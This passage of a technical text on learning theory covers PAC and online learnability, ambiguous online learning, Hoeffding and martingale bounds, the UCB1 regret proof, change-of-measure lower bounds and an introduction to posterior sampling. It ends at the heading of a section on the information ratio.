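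The calculation assumes realizability. In the agnostic version, no classifier in the class has to be perfect, and the learner's error may exceed that of the best one by at most ε. A single mistake no longer rules a classifier out, so the learner has to estimate all 1,000 error rates to within ε/2. The standard bound becomes 2 ln(2N/δ)/ε², or about 212,000 examples. The sample size depends much more on the required accuracy than on the number of classifiers. Going from 1,000 classifiers to a million increases it by only about 70% under either bound.

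So every finite class of classifiers is PAC learnable, whereas HeavenHell and its companion form an unlearnable class of just two environments. A classifier's guesses have no influence on which examples come next, so no guess can cut the learner off from later data. (PAC guarantees for agents that act need further assumptions about the environment.)

An infinite class of classifiers can be learned if its VC dimension is finite, and not otherwise. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold classifiers, which assign label 1 to numbers that are at least t and label 0 to the rest, have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single number either label but can't give the smaller of two numbers label 1 and the larger label 0. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) give the best achievable worst-case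 error after n examples as the VC dimension divided by n, up to a constant factor. If the dimension is infinite, that error does not tend to zero.

The Littlestone dimension plays the same role when an adversary chooses the examples one at a time. It is the depth of the deepest full tree of inputs, branching on whether the true label is 0 or 1, in which every path agrees with some classifier in the class. In the realizable case, it equals the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best deterministic learner. It is at most log₂ N for N classifiers, so at most 9 for 1,000 classifiers.

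Thresholds on the real line have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension. An adversary can present 0.5, label it the opposite of what the learner predicts, then move to the midpoint of the interval where the threshold can still be, and repeat this forever. This works only if the learner doesn't know the inputs in advance. If it sees a list of 1,000 inputs beforehand, there are only 1,001 possible labellings, and predicting by majority vote among them limits it to 9 mistakes. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) shows that in this setting the two dimensions together determine how fast the number of mistakes grows with the length of the list.

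A class of two-valued classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and online learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Both equivalences hold in the realizable and agnostic cases. *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* (Anderson and Benedikt, 2025) collects these standard results.

The definition for environments differs from all of these because it lets the speed vary. Its closest analogue is Bousquet and colleagues' universal learning, where the learner must succeed on every realizable distribution but the constants in the rate may depend on the distribution. Under mild conditions, *every* class of classifiers is learnable in this sense, and for any class of at least three classifiers the best rate is always exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) find four possible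 rates without realizability. Some classes of environments, however, are not learnable even under this weaker requirement, as Heaven and Hell shows.

### Hypotheses that allow several labels

Laws leave part of the world unspecified, and a classifier with one correct label per input can't represent that. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a simple version without probabilities, in which each hypothesis maps an input to a set of allowed labels. For example, a learner may want to learn a car's physics without predicting the driver. The physics rules out some next positions and permits many others.

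The learner also predicts a set. A prediction is correct if it contains the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis forbids. Leaving out the label that occurs is an overconfidence mistake, and including a forbidden label is an underconfidence mistake. The learner notices overconfidence at once but may never notice underconfidence, because it can't tell a forbidden label from an allowed one that hasn't occurred yet.

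Kosoy proves that the number of mistakes over N rounds follows one of three rates, up to logarithmic factors. The version published at the Conference on Learning Theory, Kosoy (2026), uses the Littlestone dimension and a new "ambiguous Littlestone dimension" to determine which rate applies. The number of mistakes stays bounded if both dimensions are finite, grows like √N if only the ambiguous one is infinite, and grows like N if both are infinite.

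The √N case has no counterpart in classical realizable online learning, and one of Kosoy's examples shows where it comes from. The inputs are the natural numbers and the labels are 0 and 1. Both labels are allowed everywhere except at one unknown number, where only 1 is allowed. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner can predict both labels for the first 100 appearances of each number, then predict only 1 if it has never seen a 0 there. It makes at most 100 underconfidence mistakes, all at the special number. Each overconfidence mistake requires a number to have appeared more than 100 times, so there are at most 99 of those. Waiting longer would reduce overconfidence mistakes but increase underconfidence mistakes. Kosoy's lower bound shows that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100 mistakes here, so this rule is within a factor of two of the best.

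Ambiguity raises the worst-case number of mistakes for finite classes too. With N hypotheses, the adversary can force up to N − 1 mistakes, and Kosoy gives a class that reaches this number. For 1,000 hypotheses, that is 999 mistakes, compared with at most 9 in the classical setting.

Kosoy's interest in the problem comes from wanting to build models piece by piece, which requires some notion of a partial model. Infra-Bayesianism supplies one, but its maximin rule makes the way it handles ambiguity depend on a particular reward function. In a LessWrong post about the paper, also titled *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy reports that attempts to derive efficient piecewise learning algorithms from the framework "haven't produced much so far". Kosoy also suggests that an easier problem, in which the learner predicts a single label, may be more natural, and is more optimistic about other approaches.

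The paper assumes realizability, and dropping that assumption may be hard. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies learners that predict a single label when several are acceptable. In its weakest feedback model, the learner sees one acceptable label after each round but isn't told whether its own prediction was acceptable. Regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond the number of rounds in which the best hypothesis gets the set of acceptable labels wrong. Even with three hypotheses, this regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, although the same class is easy to learn when one of the three is exactly right.

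## Concentration inequalities, martingales and the proof of an upper bound

The regret bounds quoted earlier for the upper confidence bound (UCB) policy came without a full proof. The proof uses the fact that, after enough pulls, an arm's average reward is very likely to be close to its true mean. A concentration inequality makes this precise by bounding the probability that the average differs from the mean by more than a given amount after a given number of pulls.

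### Hoeffding's inequality

Suppose X₁, …, Xₙ are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have mean μ. Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(average ≥ μ + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²),

and the same bound holds for the probability that the average is μ − ε or lower. An error of ε in either direction therefore has probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). To get within 0.05 of the mean with 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve: n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), which is 738 samples after rounding up. Accuracy is expensive, since getting within 0.005 takes a hundred times as many. Confidence is cheap. Reducing the failure probability from one in twenty to one in a million takes only 2,902 samples. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses nothing but the variance, would require 100 million.

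Jamieson's lecture notes *Interactive Machine Learning* (2026) give a short proof. Let D be the sum of the differences Xᵢ − μ, and pick any λ > 0. D reaches nε exactly when exp(λD) reaches exp(λnε), and by Markov's inequality this has probability at most E[exp(λD)]/exp(λnε). Because the samples are independent, the expectation is a product of n factors, one per sample. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) by Hoeffding's lemma, since Xᵢ − μ has mean zero and stays within an interval of length 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), which equals exp(−2nε²) when λ = 4ε.

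Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the outcomes, so it requires more samples than necessary when the outcomes vary little. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. For a lever that pays 1% of the time, it reduces the number of samples needed from 738 to about 105, but this requires knowing that the variance is small.

### Data that the learner chose

The proof used independence to split the expectation, and it fixed n in advance. A bandit learner's data can violate both conditions. Suppose a lever pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and a player pulls it once, then pulls again only if it paid. The player's final average is 0 with probability 1/2, 0.5 with probability 1/4, and 1 with probability 1/4. Its expected value is 0.375, below the lever's true mean of 0.5, because the player stops after a first pull of 0 and no later pull can raise that average. Bandit policies routinely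 create the same bias because they stop pulling arms that have done badly.

Repairing the proof requires some terms from probability theory. A filtration is the growing record of everything known after each round. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given the record, equals its current value, like a gambler's total winnings in a fair game. The change in a martingale from one round to the next is a martingale difference, and its expected value given the record is zero. In a bandit, the reward minus the mean of the arm pulled is a martingale difference, however the policy uses the record to choose the arm. A stopping time is a round that an observer can recognise from the record when it arrives. The round of the left lever's tenth pull is a stopping time, but the last round in which the left lever gives a reward is not, because recognising it would require knowing the future.

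The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality replaces independence with a condition on martingale differences. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) states a convenient form, in which Hoeffding's bound holds unchanged if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the expected value of each one given the earlier ones is always μ. The proof differs in only one step. Whatever the first n − 1 rewards were, the last factor of exp(λ∑(Xₜ − μ)) has conditional expected value at most exp(λ²/8), so we can take this bound out of the expectation and repeat the argument for the factor before it.

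The constants differ between versions of the inequality. *Stochastic Bandits with Context Distributions* (2019) assumes each difference has absolute value below B, and bounds the probability that n of them sum to more than a by exp(−a²/(2nB²)). With B = 1, the exponent is a quarter of Hoeffding's, so the 738 samples become about 2,950. Anyone checking a constant in a proof needs to know whether the inequality assumes values in an interval of length 1 or absolute values of at most 1.

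### Bounds that hold at every round

Azuma–Hoeffding allows dependence between rewards but still needs a fixed n, whereas the number of times a policy has pulled an arm is random and depends on the arm's earlier rewards. *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm* (2017) uses the standard solution, which is to prove the bound for every possible number of pulls and add up the failure probabilities. This step uses the union bound, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

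Because of the logarithm, accounting for many possible failures widens the confidence intervals only modestly. With two levers and 100,000 rounds, each lever's average could be too high or too low after any number of pulls up to 100,000, which makes 400,000 possible failures. Allowing each a probability of 0.05/400,000 makes every confidence interval only about 2.1 times as wide as a single 95% interval. For a game with no fixed end, one can allow a failure probability proportional to 1/t² at round t, because those terms have a finite sum.

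A union bound is often good enough, but it ignores how similar the averages at neighbouring rounds are. Jamieson's notes give a tighter method for a total Sₜ of fair steps of +1 or −1. For any λ, the quantity exp(λSₜ − tλ²/2) starts at 1, is never negative, and never rises in expectation. The chance that such a quantity *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Averaging it over λ with standard normal weights preserves these properties and gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

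|Sₜ| < √(2(t + 1) ln(√(t + 1)/δ)) for all t at once.

At t = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this boundary is about 1,320, compared with 860 for a bound on that round alone and 2,330 for a union bound over all rounds. *lil' UCB* (2013) proves a bound in which the extra term needed to cover every round grows only like ln ln t.

Union bounds over pull counts don't work in linear bandits, where each arm is a vector x in d dimensions and its mean reward is the inner product of x with an unknown vector θ. Pulling one arm gives information about others, so the accuracy of an estimate depends on all past pulls. The matrix A = γI + Σ xxᵀ summarises them, where the sum runs over those pulls and γ > 0 is a small constant. This matrix replaces the pull count, but it can take infinitely many values, so a union bound has no finite list to sum over.

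A self-normalised bound avoids the problem by measuring the error in units set by A itself. Let θ̂ be the least-squares estimate of θ with a penalty γ on its squared length, and suppose that the noise has tails no heavier than a standard normal distribution's and that no arm has squared length above L. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every round t,

√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀA(θ̂ − θ)) ≤ √γ‖θ‖ + √(2 ln(1/δ) + d ln(1 + tL/(dγ))).

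With ten dimensions, 100,000 rounds, δ = 0.05 and the other constants equal to 1, the right side is about 10.9. If the data determine the reward of an arm x as well as 10,000 direct pulls would (xᵀA⁻¹x = 1/10,000), its estimated reward is off by at most 10.9/√10,000, or 0.109. Bounds of this kind hold for all arms simultaneously, even if there are infinitely many. The vectors θ that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid, and the analysis of robust bandits uses a related argument.

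### Proving the bound for UCB

For ordinary bandits with finitely many arms, a union bound is enough. Auer and colleagues' version of UCB, called UCB1, assumes rewards between 0 and 1. It pulls each arm once. After t pulls in total, it gives each arm the index

average reward + √(2 ln t / s),

where s is the number of times it has pulled that arm. It then pulls the arm with the highest index. Call the square root the arm's radius. It shrinks as the arm gets more pulls and grows slowly while the arm waits.

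Let μ* be the best arm's mean, and fix a bad arm i with mean μᵢ and gap Δ = μ* − μᵢ. The good event after t pulls is that the best arm's average is less than one radius below μ*, and arm i's average is less than one radius above μᵢ. By Hoeffding's inequality, for a fixed s, an average of s rewards is off by at least the radius √(2 ln t / s) in a given direction with probability at most exp(−2s × 2 ln t / s) = t⁻⁴. The inequality applies because we can treat each arm's rewards as a list drawn before the game, from which the learner reads the next entry at each pull, so the first s entries are independent whatever the policy does. There are at most t possible values of s, so by the union bound the probability of failure is at most t⁻³ for each arm and 2t⁻³ for both. The sum of t⁻³ over all t is about 1.2, so the expected number of rounds in which the good event fails is at most about 2.4, however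 long the game lasts.

When the good event holds, the best arm's index is above μ*. UCB1 pulls the arm with the highest index, so that arm's index is above μ* too. This property is called optimism.

Suppose UCB1 pulls arm i while the good event holds. Arm i's index is above μ*, but its average is less than μᵢ plus one radius, so its index is less than μᵢ plus two radii. Hence Δ < 2√(2 ln t / s), which rearranges to

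s < 8 ln t / Δ².

The policy pulls a bad arm only while its interval is wide, and each pull narrows the interval. Over T rounds, arm i gets at most 8 ln T / Δ² + 1 pulls under the good event, including the initial pull. Failures of the good event add at most 2.4 pulls in expectation.

Each pull of arm i costs Δ. Multiplying and adding over the bad arms gives

regret ≤ Σ (8 ln T / Δᵢ + 3.4Δᵢ).

Auer and colleagues get about 4.3 instead of 3.4 because they sum the failure probabilities over pairs of pull counts. The difference is negligible. For two arms with gap 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, either version bounds the regret at about 921, compared with 10,000 for always pulling the bad arm. With these arms, the bound is larger than the most the player could lose if the game is shorter than about 7,100 rounds.

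The bound of 921 is also quite loose. Auer and colleagues analyse a more complicated policy that brings the constant 8 arbitrarily close to 1/2 but has a larger additive term. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) bounds the regret by about 72 at the same gap and horizon when rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5. Auer and colleagues also ran experiments of this size, including one with payout probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. A variant that estimates each arm's variance did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all of these experiments, but they couldn't prove a regret bound for it.

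Auer and Ortner (2011), in *UCB Revisited*, replace ln T with ln(TΔ²), which is much smaller when the gap Δ is tiny. But their theorem has larger constants, so the improved rate doesn't give a smaller bound in this example, where it comes to about 3,170.

### Removing the gaps

Splitting the arms at a threshold, as before, turns the gap-dependent bound into a gap-free one. Summing the confidence radii gives a gap-free bound more directly, and this argument extends better to problems with many arms.

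Extend the good event to cover all k arms. When it holds, the arm pulled has a gap of at most two radii, so a pull of an arm with s earlier pulls costs at most 2√(2 ln T / s). If the policy pulls arm i a total of Nᵢ times, the sum of 1/√s over those pulls is at most 2√Nᵢ. The total cost is then at most 4√(2 ln T) × Σ √Nᵢ. Since the Nᵢ add up to T, the sum of their square roots is largest when they are all equal, and then it is √(kT). This gives

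regret ≤ 4√(2kT ln T) + 2.2k,

where the last term covers the initial pulls and the rounds in which the good event fails. With two arms and 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 8,590 for every gap. At gap 0.1 that is much worse than the gap-dependent 921.

Lattimore and Szepesvári show that, under the hardest prior, every policy has regret of at least order √(kT), so no policy can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

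### Recognising the pattern in other proofs

Many longer regret proofs define a good event on which every estimate is accurate, use optimism to bound each round's regret by the width of a confidence interval, and then count how often the intervals can be wide.

In linear bandits, the good event is that θ lies in the ellipsoid at every round. An optimistic learner pulls the arm with the highest reward under any vector in the ellipsoid, so its regret in that round is at most twice the radius (10.9 in the example) times √(xᵀA⁻¹x). In place of the count, a lemma about matrices shows that the sum of xᵀA⁻¹x over all rounds is at most of order d ln T, because each pull in a poorly measured direction enlarges A in that direction. The regret is therefore at most of order d√T up to logarithms, regardless of the number of arms.

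*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents UCB as a detour on the way to an optimistic algorithm for Markov decision processes. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) derives its good event from the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality and a union bound over states, actions and times.

The good event deserves the closest attention from anyone verifying a proof, because most of the assumptions about the environment enter there. If a lever's mean drifts during the game, the arithmetic in the counting step is still correct, but the good event may no longer be likely. Optimism can then fail badly: if a lever gave no reward in its first hundred pulls and then improved, the algorithm might not try it again for a very long time.

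### When only the mean is fixed

The proof used a much weaker assumption than independent, identically distributed rewards. Suppose that before each pull of a lever, an opponent who sees the full history decides whether the lever will pay exactly half a coin, or a whole coin with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise. The rewards need not be independent or identically distributed, but their expected value given the history is always 0.5.

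The opponent reacts to the learner, so the proof can no longer use a list of rewards drawn before the game. Instead, it uses the rounds in which an arm is pulled for the first, second and later times, which are stopping times. In each of these rounds, the reward minus the mean has expected value zero given the record. These differences therefore form a martingale difference sequence (filled out with zeros if the pulls run out), and Azuma–Hoeffding gives the same t⁻⁴ as before. The rest of the proof is unchanged, including the constant 8.

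Auer and colleagues remark that their theorem needs only a fixed conditional mean for each arm. *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this assumption conditional on the full history of actions and rewards, and still gets regret of order √(kT ln T). Kosoy's treatment of robust bandits starts from the same observation, and Kosoy writes that replacing Hoeffding with Azuma–Hoeffding leads to "only mildly weaker regret bounds". In Kosoy's framework, this setting is essentially the special case in which a law fixes the expected outcome of each arm and leaves the rest of the distribution open.

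A more general law gives each arm a range of means, such as 0.3 to 0.45, and lets the environment move within it. The learner may never find out the range, because the environment could pay 0.45 on average for a thousand pulls and only then drop to 0.3. With few arms, UCB1 still does well against the maximin value m*, the highest lower end of any arm's range. The arm with that guarantee has an expected reward of at least m* on every pull, so by the one-sided form of Azuma–Hoeffding its index is at least m* in all but an expected 1.2 rounds. Consider the last time UCB1 pulls some arm while this holds, after s earlier pulls. That arm's average plus its radius must be at least m*, so the s earlier pulls earned at least s × m* − √(2s ln T). If the arm's payments have dropped, its earlier high payments have already made up for most of the loss. Adding over the arms gives

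infra-regret ≤ √(2kT ln T) + k + 1.2,

or about 2,150 for two arms and 100,000 rounds.

This bound grows with the number of arms, so it doesn't help with Kosoy's traffic lights, which have infinitely many possible settings. Kosoy leaves the case of few arms to adversarial bandit algorithms and instead assumes that the credal sets of different arms depend linearly on a shared unknown parameter, so pulling one arm can rule out hypotheses about the others.

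## Lower bounds on regret by change of measure

With two levers and a gap of 0.1, UCB1 loses at most about 921 coins in 100,000 rounds. A better policy might lose far less. To rule that out, we need a lower bound that applies to every policy, not just an analysis of UCB1.

The usual proof compares two machines that have different best levers but produce nearly the same data. A policy's choices depend only on the data, so it behaves nearly the same way on both machines, and behaviour that suits one leads to regret on the other. Heaven and Hell are the extreme case, since nothing distinguishes them before the first move. On ordinary bandits the data differ slightly, so the proof has to calculate how many plays it takes to tell the two machines apart.

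### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q is

D(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over outcomes x.

The logarithm is positive when x is more likely under P than under Q, and negative when it is less likely. D(P, Q) is therefore the average evidence that one observation provides for P over Q when P is true. It is zero if P = Q and positive otherwise.

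If lever P pays with probability 0.5 and lever Q pays with probability 0.6, the divergence D(P, Q) is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204. Divergences of independent observations add, so 100 pulls give 2.04. Between two normal distributions with variance 1, the divergence is half the squared difference in means. KL divergence isn't symmetric. If P pays half the time and Q always pays, D(P, Q) is infinite because a single failure rules out Q, while D(Q, P) is ln 2.

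The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality converts divergence into error probabilities. For any event A,

P(A) + Q(not A) ≥ ½ exp(−D(P, Q)).

Let A be the event that a test decides in favour of Q. The left side is then the sum of the test's two error probabilities. Suppose a lever pays with probability either 0.5 or 0.6, and we want to tell which, with each error probability at most 1%. After n pulls the inequality requires ½ exp(−0.0204n) ≤ 0.02, so any test needs at least 158 pulls. By Hoeffding's inequality, 922 are enough. Both numbers grow like one over the squared gap between the two payoff probabilities. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gets the same growth from Pinsker's inequality, which states that P(A) and Q(A) differ by at most √(D(P, Q)/2), but its constant gives a lower bound of only seven pulls here.

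Jamieson proves the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality in three steps. Each outcome x contributes either P(x) or Q(x) to the left side, so the left side is at least Σ min(P(x), Q(x)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at least ½(Σ √(P(x)Q(x)))². By Jensen's inequality, the squared sum is at least exp(−D(P, Q)).

### The divergence decomposition

In a bandit, the data are a whole history, whose probability depends partly on the policy. On the machine that pays with probabilities 0.5 and 0.7, the stay-or-switch policy produces (left, nothing), (right, coin) with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.175. If the right lever paid with probability 0.4 instead, the same history would have probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.1. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.7/0.4, because the policy's factors cancel, as does the left lever's. Multiplying the history's probability on the second machine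 by this ratio gives its probability on the first. This conversion is called a "change of measure".

The cancellation happens for every policy and every history. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum with one term per pull, and a pull of arm i contributes D(Pᵢ, Pᵢ′) on average, where Pᵢ and Pᵢ′ are that arm's reward distributions on the two machines. Adding over T rounds gives the divergence decomposition:

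D(history on e, history on e′) = Σ E[Nᵢ] × D(Pᵢ, Pᵢ′), summed over arms i.

Here Nᵢ is the number of pulls of arm i, and the expectation is taken on machine e. An arm that is the same on both machines contributes nothing. If the machines differ in a single arm that the policy rarely pulls, the observations provide little evidence about which machine is being played, no matter how long the game lasts.

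### The √T lower bound

Let rewards be normal with variance 1. On machine e, the left lever has mean Δ and the right has mean 0. Machine e′ is the same except that the right lever has mean 2Δ. The gap between the two levers is Δ on both machines, but the left lever is best on e and the right lever is best on e′.

Let A be the event that the policy pulls left at most T/2 times. If A occurs on e, the policy has pulled the worse lever at least T/2 times and lost at least TΔ/2. If A fails to occur on e′, the policy has again pulled the worse lever more than T/2 times. So

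R(π, e, T) + R(π, e′, T) ≥ (TΔ/2) × (P(A) + P′(not A)) ≥ (TΔ/4) exp(−D).

Only the right lever differs, by 2Δ, so each pull of it contributes (2Δ)²/2 = 2Δ² to the divergence. There are at most T such pulls, so D ≤ 2TΔ². The larger regret is at least half the sum:

max regret ≥ (TΔ/8) exp(−2TΔ²).

A larger Δ adds more regret per mistake but makes mistakes easier to avoid. The right side is largest at Δ = 1/(2√T), where it is 0.038√T. Textbooks round this down to √T/27. For T = 100,000 rounds, this Δ is about 0.0016 and the bound is about 12.

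The constant in this lower bound is weak. Replacing Bretagnolle–Huber with Pinsker's inequality in the same proof raises the bound to √T/16, or about 20. The gap-free upper bound for UCB with this kind of noise is about 12,100, roughly 600 times as large. However, the proof does show that no policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T on all such machines.

With k arms, the arm with the fewest expected pulls on e, excluding the best arm, gets at most T/(k − 1) of them. Raising that arm's mean to 2Δ gives e′, and the bound becomes √((k − 1)T)/27 for T ≥ k − 1. The choice of e′ now depends on the policy, whereas Le Cam's method, the counterpart of this argument in classical statistics, uses two distributions chosen in advance. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains that the classical methods don't give tight bounds for learners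 that choose their own data, and develops a framework that covers both this setting and the classical one.

These bounds concern expected regret. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) adapts Le Cam's and Fano's methods to the tail of the loss distribution. It gives a lower bound on the smallest threshold that a policy can keep its loss within, with probability 1 − δ, in every environment.

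### The Lai–Robbins bound

The √T bound applies to at least one machine in the pair. On a particular machine, regret may be much lower or even zero. For example, the policy "always pull left" has no regret when left is best. A useful bound for one machine has to exclude such policies, and Lai and Robbins did this in 1985 with a condition now known as consistency. A policy is consistent over a class of machines if, for every machine in the class and every power p > 0, its regret divided by T^p tends to zero.

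Take the class of all machines with coin-like levers, and let d(μᵢ, μ*) be the KL divergence between levers that pay with probabilities μᵢ and μ*. On each machine, every consistent policy satisfies

lim inf R(π, e, T)/ln T ≥ Σ Δᵢ/d(μᵢ, μ*), summed over the suboptimal arms.

The limit inferior is the lowest level to which the ratio keeps returning as T grows.

The proof again changes one lever. Suppose the levers pay with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, and the alternative machine raises the first to just above 0.6. If a policy pulls the 0.5 lever about c ln(T)/0.0204 times, the divergence is about c ln T, so the two error probabilities add up to at least roughly ½T^(−c). An error adds regret proportional to T, so regret on one of the machines is of order T^(1−c) or more. This violates consistency for any c below 1. A consistent policy must therefore pull the worse lever at least about ln(T)/0.0204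 times in the long run. At T = 100,000 that is 564 pulls at 0.1 coins each, so the leading term of the regret bound is about 56 coins.

By Pinsker's inequality, d(μᵢ, μ*) is at least 2Δᵢ², so the leading term for each arm is at most ln(T)/(2Δᵢ). The term is close to this limit when both probabilities are near one half. Auer and colleagues could therefore bring UCB1's constant of 8 down towards 1/2 with a more complicated policy, but no policy can bring it below 1/2 for all rewards between 0 and 1.

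### How 12, 56 and 921 fit together

The 921 is an upper bound on UCB1's regret at a gap of 0.1, while the 56 is the leading term of a lower bound on the regret of every consistent policy. The sixteenfold difference allows for a better policy, a better analysis of UCB1, or both.

The √T and ln T bounds differ in the order of their quantifiers. For √T, we choose the machine after fixing the policy and the horizon. For ln T, we fix the machine and let the horizon grow without limit. The two bounds are compatible, as UCB's two upper bounds are, because the hardest gap shrinks as the horizon grows.

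The 56 coins are an asymptotic figure, not a minimum at 100,000 rounds. With normal rewards of variance 1, the Lai–Robbins leading term for two arms is 2 ln(T)/Δ. At the gap of 0.0016 used above, this is about 14,600 coins, but always pulling the worse lever would lose only 158. For the 0.5 and 0.6 levers, if a policy's regret is at most 56 on this machine and on each alternative in the proof, the change-of-measure argument with T held at 100,000 guarantees only about 5 coins of regret. In *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making*, Wagenmaker and Foster work towards a theory that applies at finite horizons. They seek an algorithm that outperforms all consistent algorithms on each particular problem.

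### Knowing the best value and the gap

Extra information can remove the logarithm. In *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) consider a learner that knows the gap Δ and the best arm's mean, which they set to 0, but not which of two arms is better. Their policy first pulls each arm once. Then, at each step, it pulls the arm with the higher average reward if that average is above −Δ/2, and otherwise pulls each arm once more.

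The policy pulls the bad arm only if the bad arm's average is misleadingly high or the good arm's is misleadingly low. If the noise has tails no heavier than a standard normal distribution's, each error has probability at most exp(−sΔ²/8) after s pulls of that arm. Summing over all s gives at most 8/Δ² for each arm, so regret is at most Δ + 16/Δ for any number of rounds. For a gap of Δ = 0.1, this bound is about 160 coins. The Lai–Robbins leading term for normal rewards is 230 coins at 100,000 rounds and 414 at a billion.

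The Lai–Robbins theorem no longer applies, because its proof needs an alternative machine on which the bad arm's mean rises above 0 while the good arm stays the same, and the learner already knows that it doesn't have such a machine. The only alternative left swaps the two arms. With normal rewards, every pull of either arm then adds Δ²/2 to the divergence, so the learner finds out which machine it has whichever arms it pulls.

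Knowing only the gap isn't enough to keep regret bounded. Suppose the left arm always pays exactly 0, and the right arm has normal rewards with mean Δ or −Δ. Pulling left reveals nothing about which mean is correct. Bubeck and colleagues prove that on one of these two machines regret is at least ln(TΔ²/2)/(4Δ), which is about 16 at a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds and grows without limit as T increases. This logarithmic growth comes from the limited feedback. If the learner saw both arms' rewards in every round, it could pull right when the right arm's average was positive and left otherwise, and at a gap of 0.1 its regret would stay below about 20 for every T.

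Knowing only the best value is an intermediate case. Some policies have bounded regret on each machine, but the bound can't be of order 1/Δ across all gaps. For every T there is a machine with some gap Δ ≤ 1 on which regret is at least ln(T/139)/(2Δ).

The extra knowledge has to be correct. Suppose the learner assumes a gap of 0.1 but the means are actually 0 and −0.04. The bad arm's average then converges to −0.04, which is above the threshold of −0.05. If the good arm's first reward is low enough, the policy may never pull it again, so expected regret grows linearly with T.

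### Checking claims against lower bounds

If an upper bound beats a known lower bound, it contains either an error or an extra assumption. To find out which, a reader can compare the two theorems' hypothesis classes, feedback, noise and regret benchmarks. Bubeck and colleagues' bound of Δ + 16/Δ, for example, assumes a smaller hypothesis class. A reader can test a robust-bandit theorem in the same way if its class contains a suitably hard pair of bandits.

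*Optimally Confident UCB* (2015) uses this test to refute Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's conjecture that ln T in the gap-dependent bound can be replaced with ln(T/H), where H is the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over the suboptimal arms. The counterexample has K arms and K² rounds. One arm is worse than the best by 1/K, and the other K − 2 are worse by 1/2. The arm with the 1/K gap makes H larger than T, so the logarithm disappears and the conjectured regret is of order K. But a policy needs about ln K pulls to rule out each of the K − 2 worse arms, so its regret must be of order K ln K. The conjecture would also imply that adding one barely suboptimal arm makes a problem much easier, which the paper calls implausible.

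A false lower bound could lead a reader to reject a correct algorithm. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that the proof of Bartlett and Tewari's published lower bound for MDPs doesn't work with the standard techniques. It suggests treating the bound as a conjecture that is probably false.

A quick way to check a lower bound is to compare it with the most a policy could lose. Bubeck and colleagues state that a learner who knows the best value and the gap has regret of at least 1/(4Δ) on one of the two machines for every horizon T ≥ 1. At a gap of 0.1 this is 2.5 coins, but a learner can lose at most 0.1 coins in one round. The error is in the last line of the proof, which replaces a sum over T rounds with its limit as T grows. Counting the observations available before each round gives a correct bound of (1 − exp(−TΔ²))/(4Δ), which at this gap is about 0.025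 coins after one round, 1.6 after a hundred and 2.5 after a thousand.

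## Posterior sampling, the information ratio and the decision-estimation coefficient

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling after its inventor, explores by randomly sampling from the agent's beliefs instead of adding a bonus to each arm's average reward, as UCB1 does. The agent starts with a prior over environments. In each round it draws one environment from its current posterior, takes the action that would be best in that environment, and updates the posterior on the result.

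The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for a lever with an unknown payout probability. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b), and Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior. Each payout raises a by 1, and each failure raises b by 1. Suppose both levers start at Beta(1, 1).

- In round 1 the agent draws a payout probability for each lever, say 0.62 for the left and 0.35 for the right. It pulls left and gets nothing, so the left lever moves to Beta(1, 2).
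- In round 2 the left lever's draw tends to be lower, and the agent pulls right with probability 2/3. Suppose it does and gets a coin. The right lever moves to Beta(2, 1).
- In round 3 the agent pulls right with probability 5/6. Suppose it does and gets nothing. The right lever moves to Beta(2, 2), and the probability of pulling it next falls to 0.7.

Each of these probabilities equals the posterior probability that the right lever is the better one. This holds in general because the sampled environment has the same distribution as the agent's beliefs about the true one, so some authors call the method "probability matching".

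The matching protects the agent from the mistake of the player who pulls each lever once and then sticks with the higher average. If the left lever pays on its first pull and the right doesn't, posterior sampling still pulls the right one next with probability 1/6. (In a bandit the agent can draw a new environment every round, whereas in environments with states it usually has to follow one draw for many steps.)

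### The information ratio

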